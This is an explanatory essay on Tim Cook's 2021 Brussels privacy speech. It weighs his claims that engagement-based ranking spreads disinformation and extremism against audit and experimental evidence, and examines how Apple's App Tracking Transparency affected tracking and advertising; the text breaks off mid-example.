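# Tim Cook's 2021 speech on engagement algorithms, disinformation and advertising technology

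## What Cook said and how the argument runs

On 28 January 2021 Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, spoke by video to Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a yearly Brussels conference for regulators, lawyers, academics and campaigners. Most of his talk was about who gathers personal data, how little users know about it, and what Apple was doing to limit the practice. Towards the end he argued that some companies want people to stay on their services as long as possible, and that the algorithms serving this aim also promote conspiracy theories and steer people towards extremist groups.

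Social networks such as Facebook are free to use and earn their money from advertisers, who will generally pay more to reach a person they know something about. Apple makes the iPhone, on which many people use these networks, and sets the rules for the apps that run on it. One rule, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), requires apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. It took effect in April 2021, a few months after Cook spoke.

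### The occasion

Cook spoke on 28 January, Data Privacy Day, at the CPDP conference, which met entirely online because of the pandemic and had 542 speakers and 85 panels (CPDP, 2021). Apple sponsored the conference, as 9to5Mac reported beforehand. Cook's talk opened a session on user choice and trust in advertising, and Apple's senior director for privacy sat on the panel.

Three weeks before the speech, a crowd had stormed the US Capitol while Congress was confirming Joe Biden's election, and critics held social networks partly responsible. The day before the speech, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told analysts on an earnings call that ATT served Apple's competitive interests. Apple had planned to introduce the rule in September 2020 but delayed it amid complaints from Facebook and advertisers, and now promised it for early spring.

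Cook named no company and referred instead to "a business" built on misleading users. Nellis (2021), in *Apple's Tim Cook criticizes social media practices, intensifying Facebook conflict*, noted the omission for Reuters, but few reporters doubted that he meant Facebook. Deutsche Welle ran its story as *Apple CEO Tim Cook calls out Facebook amid widening rift* (2021). MacRumors, an Apple news site that printed the prepared remarks in full, was blunter, writing in its headline that Cook had implied that Facebook's pursuit of engagement ends in polarization and violence. Snell (2021), in *Cook*, described "companies like Facebook" as deserving reform in the headline of a second transcript.

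### The speech in order

Cook began by recalling a visit to Brussels in 2018, when he had warned of a "data-industrial complex", his name for the trade in personal data. He now described an "interconnected ecosystem" of companies, data brokers (firms that collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with), and "purveyors of fake news and peddlers of division". He said this ecosystem degrades the right to privacy first, "and our social fabric by consequence", an early link between the two halves of the speech.

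Cook then praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and said it had proved "cynics and doomsayers wrong". He welcomed a recent ballot initiative in California and called for a comprehensive privacy law in the United States, along with worldwide laws and new international agreements. He wanted these to ensure data minimization (collecting no more than a service needs), let users know what companies collect and access it, and keep that data secure.

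Cook then described Apple's own measures. Privacy labels in the App Store would show what data each app collects, and ATT would give users a say over tracking. He said the average app contains six trackers, code that often exists to identify people and record their behaviour across apps. Apple took that figure from a 2020 study by the British competition authority. Cook acknowledged that some people may find tracking worthwhile "for more targeted ads", but he suspected that many others would not. He added that advertising had "existed and thrived for decades" without troves of personal data.

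Cook then said "we should not look away from the bigger picture" and turned to conspiracy theories "juiced by algorithms" and a theory of technology on which "all engagement is good engagement". He asked about the consequences of prioritizing conspiracy theories and incitement because they draw engagement, of rewarding content that undermines trust in vaccines, and of watching thousands of users join extremist groups while an algorithm recommends more of them. He then warned that a "social dilemma" must not become a "social catastrophe", alluding to the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In the rest of the speech, he contrasted tools that "prize our attention" with the kind of technology Apple says it makes, which helps people sleep and tells them when they have had enough.

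### The terms, in one example

The paper Cook cited for his figure of six trackers, Apple's *A Day in the Life of Your Data* (2021), follows a father, John, and his seven-year-old daughter, Emma, through a day at the playground. On the way there, Emma plays a game on John's tablet. As the game loads, advertisers bid for ad space in an automatic auction, using what they know about John and Emma, and Emma sees an advertisement for a scooter. The advertisers' agents then monitor whether anyone clicks on the advertisement or buys the scooter, and keep advertising it to the family in other apps. This is **cross-app tracking**, which links a person's activity across the apps and sites of different companies, usually to target or measure advertising. Apple's definition of tracking for developers is similar but also includes sharing data with brokers.

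In Apple's story, John takes a selfie with Emma at the playground and posts it on a social media app. To extend the story, suppose John's friends like the picture, comment on it, or look at it for longer than they look at other posts. These are forms of **engagement**, which means anything users do with content that a platform can measure, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time. The app's record of this engagement is **first-party data** because the company gathered it inside its own app. When John next opens the app, a statistical model estimates how likely he is to click on, reply to or keep watching each available post, and the app puts the likeliest posts at the top, which is called **engagement-based ranking**. The same method can choose which groups to recommend to him.

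Suppose one of those posts makes a false claim about a vaccine. If its author knows the claim is false and spreads it on purpose, it is **disinformation**. A neighbour who believes the post and passes it on is spreading **misinformation**, the wider term for false claims spread with or without intent to deceive. Most studies measure misinformation because checking a claim is far easier than establishing a motive. Cook used the word disinformation, but the mechanism he described does not depend on the author's intent.

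In this example the app can rank the vaccine post highly for John using only his behaviour inside the app, without the scooter company's trackers. Engagement-based ranking and cross-app tracking are separate practices, though one company may well do both and may use data from one to improve the other. Much of the difficulty in Cook's argument comes from moving between the two practices.

### Five claims

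Cook did not number his points. Taken apart, the argument consists of five claims, which he supported in very different degrees.

| Claim | What it asserts | Cook's words |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking claim | Companies gather personal data across apps without users' real knowledge or choice | "what the user sees is not always what they get" |
| Incentive claim | Platforms maximize engagement in order to collect data and sell targeted advertising | "all with the goal of collecting as much data as possible" |
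| Amplification claim | Ranking for engagement promotes conspiracy theories, incitement and extremist groups | "simply because of their high rates of engagement" |
| Harm claim | This promotion costs society polarization, lost trust and violence | "of polarization, of lost trust and, yes, of violence" |
| Remedy claim | User consent to tracking, together with privacy law, answers the problem | "users will have a say over this kind of tracking" |

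Cook cited a source only for the tracking claim. He made the amplification claim almost entirely through questions, and asking about the consequences of prioritizing conspiracy theories assumes that platforms prioritize them. This is ordinary in a speech of this kind, but it means the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The claim also covers both how platforms order posts in a feed and how they suggest groups to join, which need separate evidence.

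The tracking claim could be true even if every claim after it is false. The harm claim depends on the amplification claim, because ranking can hardly cause violence by promoting extremism if it does not promote extremism. Only the incentive claim connects data collection with the ranking of content, so the argument as a whole depends on it.

A rival explanation is that the platform wants attention, and data are a useful by-product. A platform that keeps a user scrolling for another ten minutes can show them more advertisements, whether or not it learns anything about them. The Associated Press report of the speech, carried by CKOM, describes the Netflix film, roughly, as being about how Facebook's algorithms manipulate people into looking at advertisements. Cook said at one point that the goal was collecting data and at another that it was serving ever more invasively targeted advertisements.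 He did not consider what a platform would want if it could not target advertisements at all.

### Two readings of the remedy

The remedy claim has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, ATT addresses only the tracking claim, by letting people refuse tracking across apps. On the strong reading, it also helps against disinformation and extremism by making engagement less profitable.

Cook stated the weak reading outright. He introduced ATT as "returning control to users", and every specific benefit he claimed for it concerned data. He never said that its prompt would reduce the reach of any conspiracy theory.

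Cook did suggest that privacy reform would help with the wider dangers he described, mostly through the order of his points. He ends the passage on ATT by saying that a certain kind of business deserves reform, and his next sentence turns to "the bigger picture" of algorithms and violence. A listener would naturally suppose that the reform bears on those dangers. Cook also called the dispute over ATT "a microcosm" of a longer debate and said the feature could "make things better for everybody". His early remark about the social fabric supports the same reading, since if losing privacy harms society, restoring it ought to help.

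Apple came closer to saying so in its publicity. Its press release for Data Privacy Day (Apple, 2021) included an endorsement from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of social media. Harris gave the strong reading, saying that the change moved the industry away from the "secretive profiling and microtargeting" behind many of the problems in *The Social Dilemma*. In the same release, Gus Hosein of Privacy International gave the weak reading, praising the new tools for giving people control over "invisible leakage" of their data. He also asked for enforceable regulation.

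Privacy law could in principle reach further than ATT. A strict data minimization rule would limit what the social media app may record about John within the app itself, and so might restrict the data that the ranking model needs. ATT does not restrict that data, so the strong reading is easier to defend for the legal half of Cook's remedy than for the half that Apple was about to ship. But Cook proposed no rule about ranking or recommendation as such, which is odd in a speech in which he blames algorithms for violence.

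### Earlier and later versions

Cook had been moving towards this argument for some years. In a November 2017 television interview, he played down the political advertisements that foreign governments had bought during the 2016 US election. He said the bigger issue was the use of social media tools to divide and manipulate people and to spread fake news (Fortune, 2017).

The following year, in *International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners Keynote*, Cook (2018) told regulators in Brussels that platforms and algorithms can "magnify our worst human tendencies". In his account, companies assemble scraps of data into a profile and run it through algorithms that serve "increasingly extreme content", until harmless preferences become "hardened convictions". He gave the example of someone whose favourite colour is green and who ends up reading about the threat from people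 who like orange.

The 2018 argument differs from the 2021 one, although the two sound alike. In 2018 the profile leads to the extreme content, so a company with less data would have less to build a profile from. The strong reading of the remedy follows fairly directly from this. In 2021 engagement drives the promotion of extreme content, and the platform hopes to gain data as a result. Privacy protection can then help only indirectly, by making engagement less rewarding. Cook seems not to have remarked on the change.

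He also dropped a passage on artificial intelligence. In 2018 he had said that advancing AI by collecting huge personal profiles was "laziness, not efficiency". The 2021 speech is about algorithms and never mentions AI. AI came up that day only because a Fast Company interviewer asked whether it was a threat and how it ranked beside privacy. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook* (2021) summarizes his answer as saying that both could be used negatively.

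Cook later repeated parts of the argument and dropped others. In October 2021 he worried about "endless, mindless scrolling", according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Wants Apple Devices to Be Used for Creativity* (2021), a complaint about how people spend their time. He gave his next big privacy speech in April 2022, to the International Association of Privacy Professionals in Washington. In the transcript at 9to5Mac, he again refers to the data-industrial complex and makes the tracking claim in full, illustrating it with a stranger who films you as you drive your child to school. He doesn't discuss engagement, ranking or conspiracy theories, and he mentions disinformation only once, in a list of security threats that includes scams and data breaches. The association's own report, Bracy's *Apple's Tim Cook* (2022), highlighted his new concern, which was legislation that would force Apple to allow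 apps from outside its App Store.

By March 2026 Cook was repeating little of the wider argument. *Tim Cook talks Apple's 50th anniversary, future of AI and privacy* (Najib, Simon and Brady, 2026) reports an interview in which he regretted endless scrolling and explained how Apple protects data when its devices use AI, but it includes no remark on disinformation. John Ternus replaced Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook*, 2026). Cook is now executive chairman, and Apple (2026) has assigned him to deal with policymakers around the world, the audience he was addressing in 2021.

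## Whether ranking for engagement spreads falsehood and divides people

A platform can show a false or hostile post to a million extra people without changing what any of them believe. Researchers can test whether ranking for engagement amplifies such posts by comparing what people see in different feeds. To test whether seeing the posts harms people, they need experiments on attitudes or records of behaviour.

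### How a ranker adds up reactions

To put posts in order for John, the app in the earlier example has to combine its separate estimates for each kind of reaction into a single score. X, known as Twitter until July 2023, published much of its method in March of that year. It multiplied the probability of each reaction by a fixed weight and added up the results:

S = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability that the user reacts in a certain way, and w is the weight of that reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, among others. Suppose post A is a careful account of a vaccine trial and post B is a one-line claim that the trial was a fraud. The probabilities for John are invented:

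| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.135 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.205 |
| Post B | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.027 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.277 |

Post B scores higher than post A, even though John is five times as likely to reply to A and a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. He is much more likely to like or repost B, and in the formula those quick reactions outweigh the lower chance of a reply. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, post A now scores 0.12 and post B 0.26, so B's lead grows.

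The formula doesn't measure whether a post is true or whether John will be glad he saw it. Platforms treat engagement as a sign that people value a post, which is often fair, since people tend to like and share things they enjoy. But people also reply to posts that annoy them and linger over ones they wish they hadn't seen, and the ranker counts those reactions too.

Ranking can also create a feedback loop in which some readers' choices affect what others read. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, asked participants to pick news articles from a list that changed as people clicked. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other gave a large bonus to articles that readers highlighted, a stand-in for liking or sharing, and ranked articles separately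 for left, centre and right. Readers with extreme views highlighted more, which pushed their favourites up the list, where more moderate readers on the same side clicked on them. What people read became more extreme and more divided. The experiment did not measure their opinions, and it cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of personalization.

### Posts from unreliable sources

Li and Gao tested whether adding up reactions favours misinformation. They rebuilt X's ranking system on a small scale and ran it in a simulation, using 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They classed posts as low- or high-credibility by the websites they linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up on average 33.0% of a low-credibility post's replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% for a high-credibility post. Low-credibility posts therefore look more like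 post B, and Li and Gao argue that the additive formula shows them to more people than a formula that required some replies would.

Li and Gao propose multiplying the score by a gate, σ((R − θ)/s). R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, s sets how sharply the gate closes, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from zero to one. In the example, R is 0.135 for post A and 0.027 for post B. With θ at 0.1 and s at 0.03, post A keeps 76% of its score and post B keeps 8%, so A ranks higher, with 0.156 to B's 0.022. In the simulation, thresholds in the range they recommend cut low-credibility posts' share of all exposure by 5% to 8%. Changing the weights worked much less well. About three-quarters of the 2,083 combinations they tried shifted exposure toward low-credibility posts.

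This is weaker evidence about misinformation than the paper's title suggests. Low-credibility posts on X got about a third as many views on average as high-credibility ones, so any advantage is relative to how they would do under a different formula. A website's reputation is also a rough guide to whether a particular post is true. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate did not push the misleading ones down further than the rest. Posts that X users had attached fact-checking notes to depended less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would tend not to push them down.

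The fix also depends on replies being thoughtful, which they may not be. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that American users said they held with the values expressed in posts they reacted to. The values in posts they liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The values in posts they replied to hardly matched at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up less than 7% of the reactions recorded, so the estimates for replies are uncertain. If they are right, a ranker that requires replies may just promote arguments.

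### Divisive posts and extremist groups

Audits of real feeds give better evidence of what engagement-based ranking promotes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the top ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 American users in February 2023 with the ten latest posts from accounts that each user followed. The users answered questions about both sets. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on how much the posts normally vary). Among political posts, those chosen by the algorithm also expressed more anger, by 0.75 SD. Readers said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they wanted to see these posts less than the political posts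 in the chronological set, by 0.18 SD. Across all posts, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

The comparison was with accounts that users had chosen to follow, so a taste for angry accounts cannot explain the result. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found much the same for emotional and toxic posts. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter at only one point in time, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. More importantly for Cook's argument, they measured hostility, not falsehood. Li and Gao cite a 2024 study by Corsi that documents the amplification of low-credibility content on Twitter, but the evidence that ranking promotes anger is considerably stronger than the evidence that it promotes conspiracy theories.

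Cook also blamed algorithms for steering people into extremist groups. The main evidence for this comes from inside Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, describes an internal presentation from 2016. A Facebook researcher had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, chiefly two features that suggested groups to users. Other employees told the newspaper that the problem was not confined to Germany.

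A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had strengthened its policies. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, published the next day, Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen (2020), accused the newspaper of ignoring much of the company's work, including new limits on which groups it recommended. He did not mention the 64% figure.

The figure shows how people arrived at these groups, but some would have joined without a suggestion. It also lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was promoting groups in general, including extremist ones. Even so, Facebook was suggesting extremist groups to people who then joined them, which is close to what Cook described. He also said that engagement was the reason, which the figure can't confirm or rule out.

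On an earnings call on 27 January 2021, the day before Cook spoke, Zuckerberg criticized ATT and announced that Facebook would stop recommending civic and political groups for the long term. Facebook had already adopted the policy in the United States and would extend it worldwide, according to *Facebook to stop recommending political groups to users* (2021), an AFP report in The Vibes. But Zuckerberg had told Congress the previous October that Facebook had stopped recommending such groups, and a week before the speech Yin and Ng (2021) reported in *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* that it had not. The announcement therefore made Cook's complaint out of date only if Facebook kept its new promise.

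### Facebook's defence of its ranking

Two months after the speech, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, answered the company's critics in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021). He argues that users shape their own feeds through the friends, pages and groups they choose. In the full text, which SmartCompany republished, he adds that Facebook demotes clickbait, sensational health claims and posts that fact-checkers rate false. He says advertisers do not want to appear beside hateful content, so Facebook would gain nothing by promoting it. He also points to a 2018 change that favoured posts from friends and family over those from public pages and reduced time spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day.

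Clegg is right that Facebook did not simply maximize engagement, so the formula above is too simple to describe its feed. But demoting clickbait makes sense only if the ranker would otherwise have shown it to more people. The 2018 change is also a poor example because, although it reduced viewing time on Facebook, D'Ignazi and colleagues read it as giving more weight to active engagement, which includes comments and shares. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, Facebook conceded that the change had made people more likely to come across posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

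His other two points are only partly right. On Twitter, at least, Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked feed than in posts from the accounts people had chosen to follow. Advertisers may well avoid hate speech, which Clegg says accounts for seven or eight of every 10,000 views on Facebook. But a post can divide people without being hateful enough to put advertisers off.

### Effects on political attitudes

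Most experiments on the harm claim measure **affective polarization**, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and take the difference.

Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran the largest early experiments during the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and measured the effects over up to three months. People engaged less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarization. For a time, these results looked like strong evidence against the claim that ranking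 for engagement causes harm.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, have since given a reason to doubt it. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Some of these moved to the algorithmic feed, and they came to differ from those who stayed put:

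- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

Across all the questions on policy and current events, their views became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not measurably change.

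Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. The algorithm was turned on for one group and off for another, so the study did not test whether anyone's new opinions lasted. Still, this is a plausible explanation for the Meta results. Most people in those experiments had presumably used a ranked feed for a long time, and its effects may have continued after it was removed.

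Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking can change political opinions, which is serious, but they found no effect on the polarization Cook had warned about. The direction of the change in opinions may also be specific to X.

Other researchers have altered the ranking instead of removing it. In a 2025 study, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap on the feeling thermometer had narrowed by about two degrees.

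Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried something similar on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts with ones that might appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

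Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as American polarization has typically grown in two and a half years. The comparison with the national trend makes the effect sound much larger, but only because that trend is slow. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence. Their results suggest that people would dislike their opponents slightly less if platforms ranked posts differently, but do not show whether the usual feed is worse than no ranking at all.

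### What short experiments can miss

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, which limits what they can find. Suppose a politician notices that her angriest posts reach the most people and starts to write more of them. Her rivals do the same, and journalists report on the row. People with chronological feeds then see angrier posts too, and hear about them from friends, so comparing the two groups will not reveal the change. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta experiment.

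Stray and colleagues expect that their own alternatives would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, partly because politicians and journalists would adjust what they post. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Both are good reasons to think that small experimental effects could be underestimates, but neither shows that the true effects are much larger.

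Comparing whole countries avoids the problem but creates others. Clegg cites Stanford research covering nine countries over 40 years, in which polarization sometimes rose before Facebook existed and sometimes fell as its use spread. That is strong evidence against Facebook being the main cause of polarization. We can learn much less from it about whether ranking contributed modestly, because so much else differs between countries and decades.

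### Trust, vaccines and violence

There is less evidence on lost trust. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds raised people's trust in others by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, although this was not among the study's main outcomes. But Cook was talking about trust in vaccines, and neither this experiment nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues reports any effect on it. Clegg conceded that messages from doctors will never be as engaging as celebrity gossip, and said that Facebook had therefore placed official information about Covid-19 at the top of people's feeds. This implies that engagement alone would not have put accurate health advice there, but it doesn't show whether ranking for engagement put anyone off a vaccine.

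The best causal evidence on violence again comes from Germany. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more attacks on refugees in places with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar places. To test whether social media was responsible, Müller and Schwarz looked at major internet and Facebook outages. A draft of the study (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) reports that the outages removed the link entirely.

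An outage cuts people off from all of Facebook, including groups, comments and private messages as well as the ranked feed. The study is therefore evidence that access to social media contributed to attacks, but it doesn't show that ranking did. The method is hard to apply to the storming of the US Capitol, which was a single event in one place. In its memo, Facebook rejects the suggestion that the riot would not have happened without social media, and blames the rioters and the politicians who encouraged them.

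In a later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that a German law on moderating online content reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This suggests that what people see on a platform can affect how much violence follows, but ranking the same posts lower might not have had the same effect as moderating them.

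## Whether limiting tracking changes what platforms promote

A social network can rank its feed using first-party data, so ATT could reduce tracking without changing the feed. The feed might still change if lower ad prices affect how hard platforms work to hold people's attention.

### How tracking across apps works

Most tracking starts with code that developers put into their own apps. The developer of Emma's game may want to show advertisements, count players or let them log in with Facebook, and adding another company's ready-made bundle of code is easier than writing new code. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these bundles in 2020, and its *Appendix G* explains that the code inherits whatever permissions the user gives the app. If John lets one app see his location and another see his contacts, a tracker inside both apps can get both kinds of data, and he sees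 no sign of it on the screen.

To link what John does in different apps, a tracker has to recognize his device. Apple gives each iPhone and iPad a random number, the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA). Before ATT, every app could read it unless the owner had turned on a setting that blocked it, as roughly a fifth of owners had. Matching a purchase to an advertisement then took four steps:

1. The game shows the scooter advertisement, and an advertising company records the tablet's IDFA.
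2. John later buys the scooter in the shop's app on the same tablet.
3. Tracking code in the shop's app reports the purchase and the IDFA.
4. The advertising company finds the same IDFA in both records and credits the advertisement with the sale.

Advertising companies also use these reports to choose who sees an advertisement next. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trains a model on purchases made elsewhere, then shows the advertisement to people who seem likely to buy. Without the reports, a shop loses its record of what worked and some of its ability to find customers.

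### Where the six trackers came from

Cook's figure of six trackers per app describes Android phones. The CMA took it from a 2018 study by Razaghpanah and colleagues, who recorded the traffic of 14,599 Android apps on users' phones. The average app contacted 11 outside domains, six of them for tracking. Apple left out the CMA's statement that it could not assess how common tracking was on Apple's own devices, whose closed design makes them harder to study.

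Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) found in *Goodbye Tracking?* that iPhone apps from before ATT contained 3.7 tracking libraries on average and contacted 4.0 tracking domains when first opened. The researchers ran each app for only 30 seconds without touching it, so they probably missed some tracking. Cook's number came from phones other than iPhones, but it was not wildly off. His claim about tracking doesn't depend on that number. The CMA concluded that most users are probably unaware of how far companies can track them and cannot make informed decisions about it.

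### What ATT changed

If John taps "Ask App Not to Track" when an app asks to track him, his phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the IDFA. Apple's rules also forbid the developer to track him by other means, such as his email address or **fingerprinting**, which combines details like the phone's model, language and network until few other devices match. The phone withholds the IDFA, but Apple has to catch developers who track him in other ways, and it cannot see what happens on their servers.

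Most people refuse tracking when an app asks. Flurry, an analytics firm, reported in May 2021 that 96% of American users had refused, while other early estimates went as low as 60%. By 2025 Adjust, which measures app advertising, put average consent at about 35%. These figures depend on which apps a firm samples and whether it counts people who never saw the prompt. Cook was right to suspect that many people would say no, though they lose little by refusing, since Apple does not let developers withhold features from people who refuse.

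Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps with versions of the same apps updated after ATT took effect. Before ATT, 26% of the apps they tested sent the IDFA over the internet. Afterwards, none did when tracking was refused. But the average number of tracking libraries per app barely changed, at 3.6, and the proportion of apps that shared the phone's model rose from 60.2% to 74.5%. Nine apps used code from a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to generate a shared identifier by fingerprinting. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February, some apps were still fetching the identifier and others had encrypted the traffic.

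The library count understates ATT's effect, because a library can stay in an app after losing access to the IDFA. The most common library was Apple's own tool for measuring advertisements without identifying people. Kollnig and colleagues think the rule hindered small data brokers, while companies with many logged-in users could still link activity through email addresses and sign-ins. They also found that Apple's privacy labels, which Cook had praised alongside ATT, were often wrong. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 80% contained at least one tracking library.

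Limiting tracking may have benefited people in ways that have little to do with advertising. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) compared American postal areas with more and fewer iPhone users before and after ATT. A 10% higher share of iPhone users was associated with about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud once the rule was in force. This suggests that limiting how personal data circulates protects people from some crimes, which is a good argument for the weak reading of Cook's remedy.

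### A user who refuses

If John refuses tracking in every app, the social media app can no longer use the IDFA to connect him with the scooter shop. But it keeps its first-party data, so the order of his feed need not change, and the false vaccine post can remain above the careful one. The app can also keep suggesting groups to him in the same way.

A platform might also use data from other apps in its ranking, and John's refusal would then make its predictions less accurate. But the platform would still rank posts by predicted engagement, and John might see either more or fewer conspiracy theories as a result of the lower accuracy.

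### Data or attention

Cook said that platforms promote engaging content to collect data. His claim has some merit, since Meta can use what people do on Facebook and Instagram to inform advertising. But if data were the main goal, a platform that could not use that data to target advertisements would have much less reason to keep people scrolling.

Advertising without tracking already exists. A company can choose an advertisement to suit the page, such as one for scooters beside a photograph of a playground, without knowing who is looking. The version of *A Day in the Life of Your Data* dated the day of Cook's speech recommended these contextual advertisements as an alternative to tracking, but Apple left that passage out of the April version. A social network that sold only contextual advertisements would still profit from John's attention. Commercial television has chased ratings for decades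 for much the same reason. Cook's remark that advertising thrived for decades without personal data therefore counts against his incentive claim.

Subscription services also have a reason to seek engagement, so a company can rank for it without selling targeted advertising. Netflix carried no advertisements in January 2021, when Cook spoke, yet it recommended programmes by predicting what each member would watch. Two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* that getting members to watch more was correlated with keeping them subscribed. However, Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so its recommendations could not promote a stranger's post about vaccines.

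Data help a platform hold attention and sell it to advertisers for more. Tracking therefore does make engagement more profitable, as the incentive claim holds, but the claim is wrong if it means that platforms would stop seeking engagement if they couldn't track users.

### What ATT did to advertising

The strong reading of the remedy can still hold despite this objection. If ATT lowers what platforms earn from each minute of attention, they have less to gain from promoting content that holds people's attention. This argument depends on tracking making advertisements more valuable, and there is good evidence that it does.

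In autumn 2021 Wernerfelt and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on small parts of more than 70,000 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. In one part of each campaign, Meta aimed the advertisements at people it expected to buy, using reports of purchases made elsewhere. In another, it aimed them at people it expected to click, using clicks, which it can observe itself. Some users in each part did not get the advertisement, so the researchers could work out how many extra customers it had gained. Without the purchase reports, the median cost of an extra customer rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

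Two of the researchers worked at Meta during the study, which gives some reason for caution, although the company had no right to block publication over the results. The experiment also shows what happens when one advertiser loses the data while its rivals keep them, whereas ATT affected everyone at once, so prices and advertisers' habits could adjust.

Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied ATT itself in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, using data on the spending and results of over 4,200 online retailers. Among advertisements from the same firm, they found that people became 37% less likely to click on those that relied on purchase data, relative to those aimed at clicks. Firms moved spending from Meta to Google, but those that had depended most on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent firms, depending on the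 method used. Smaller firms bore most of the loss. Facebook had warned of this in newspaper advertisements in December 2020, quoted in CMS's *Universal, humanistic* (2021), a law firm's note on Cook's speech. The warning served Facebook's interests but seems to have been largely correct.

Meta also suffered at first. In February 2022 it forecast that ATT would cost it about $10 billion that year, and its shares fell by 26%, as *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) recounts. Meta had also reported a slight fall in Facebook's daily users and warned of competition from TikTok, so ATT was not the only reason. Its revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, its first annual fall, then rose to $164.5 billion in 2024 and about $201 billion in 2025. ATT plainly did not ruin Meta's business, though Meta may have earned more without it.

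### Whether cheaper attention changes the feed

A platform's advertising revenue can be written as:

revenue = minutes × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose John spends 30 minutes a day on the app and sees one advertisement a minute, each of which earns the platform one cent. Suppose also that ATT cuts the price of an advertisement by a quarter. This is roughly what would happen if an advertiser in the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues lowered its bids until gaining a customer cost the same as before. The platform is considering a ranking change that would keep John scrolling for ten more minutes.

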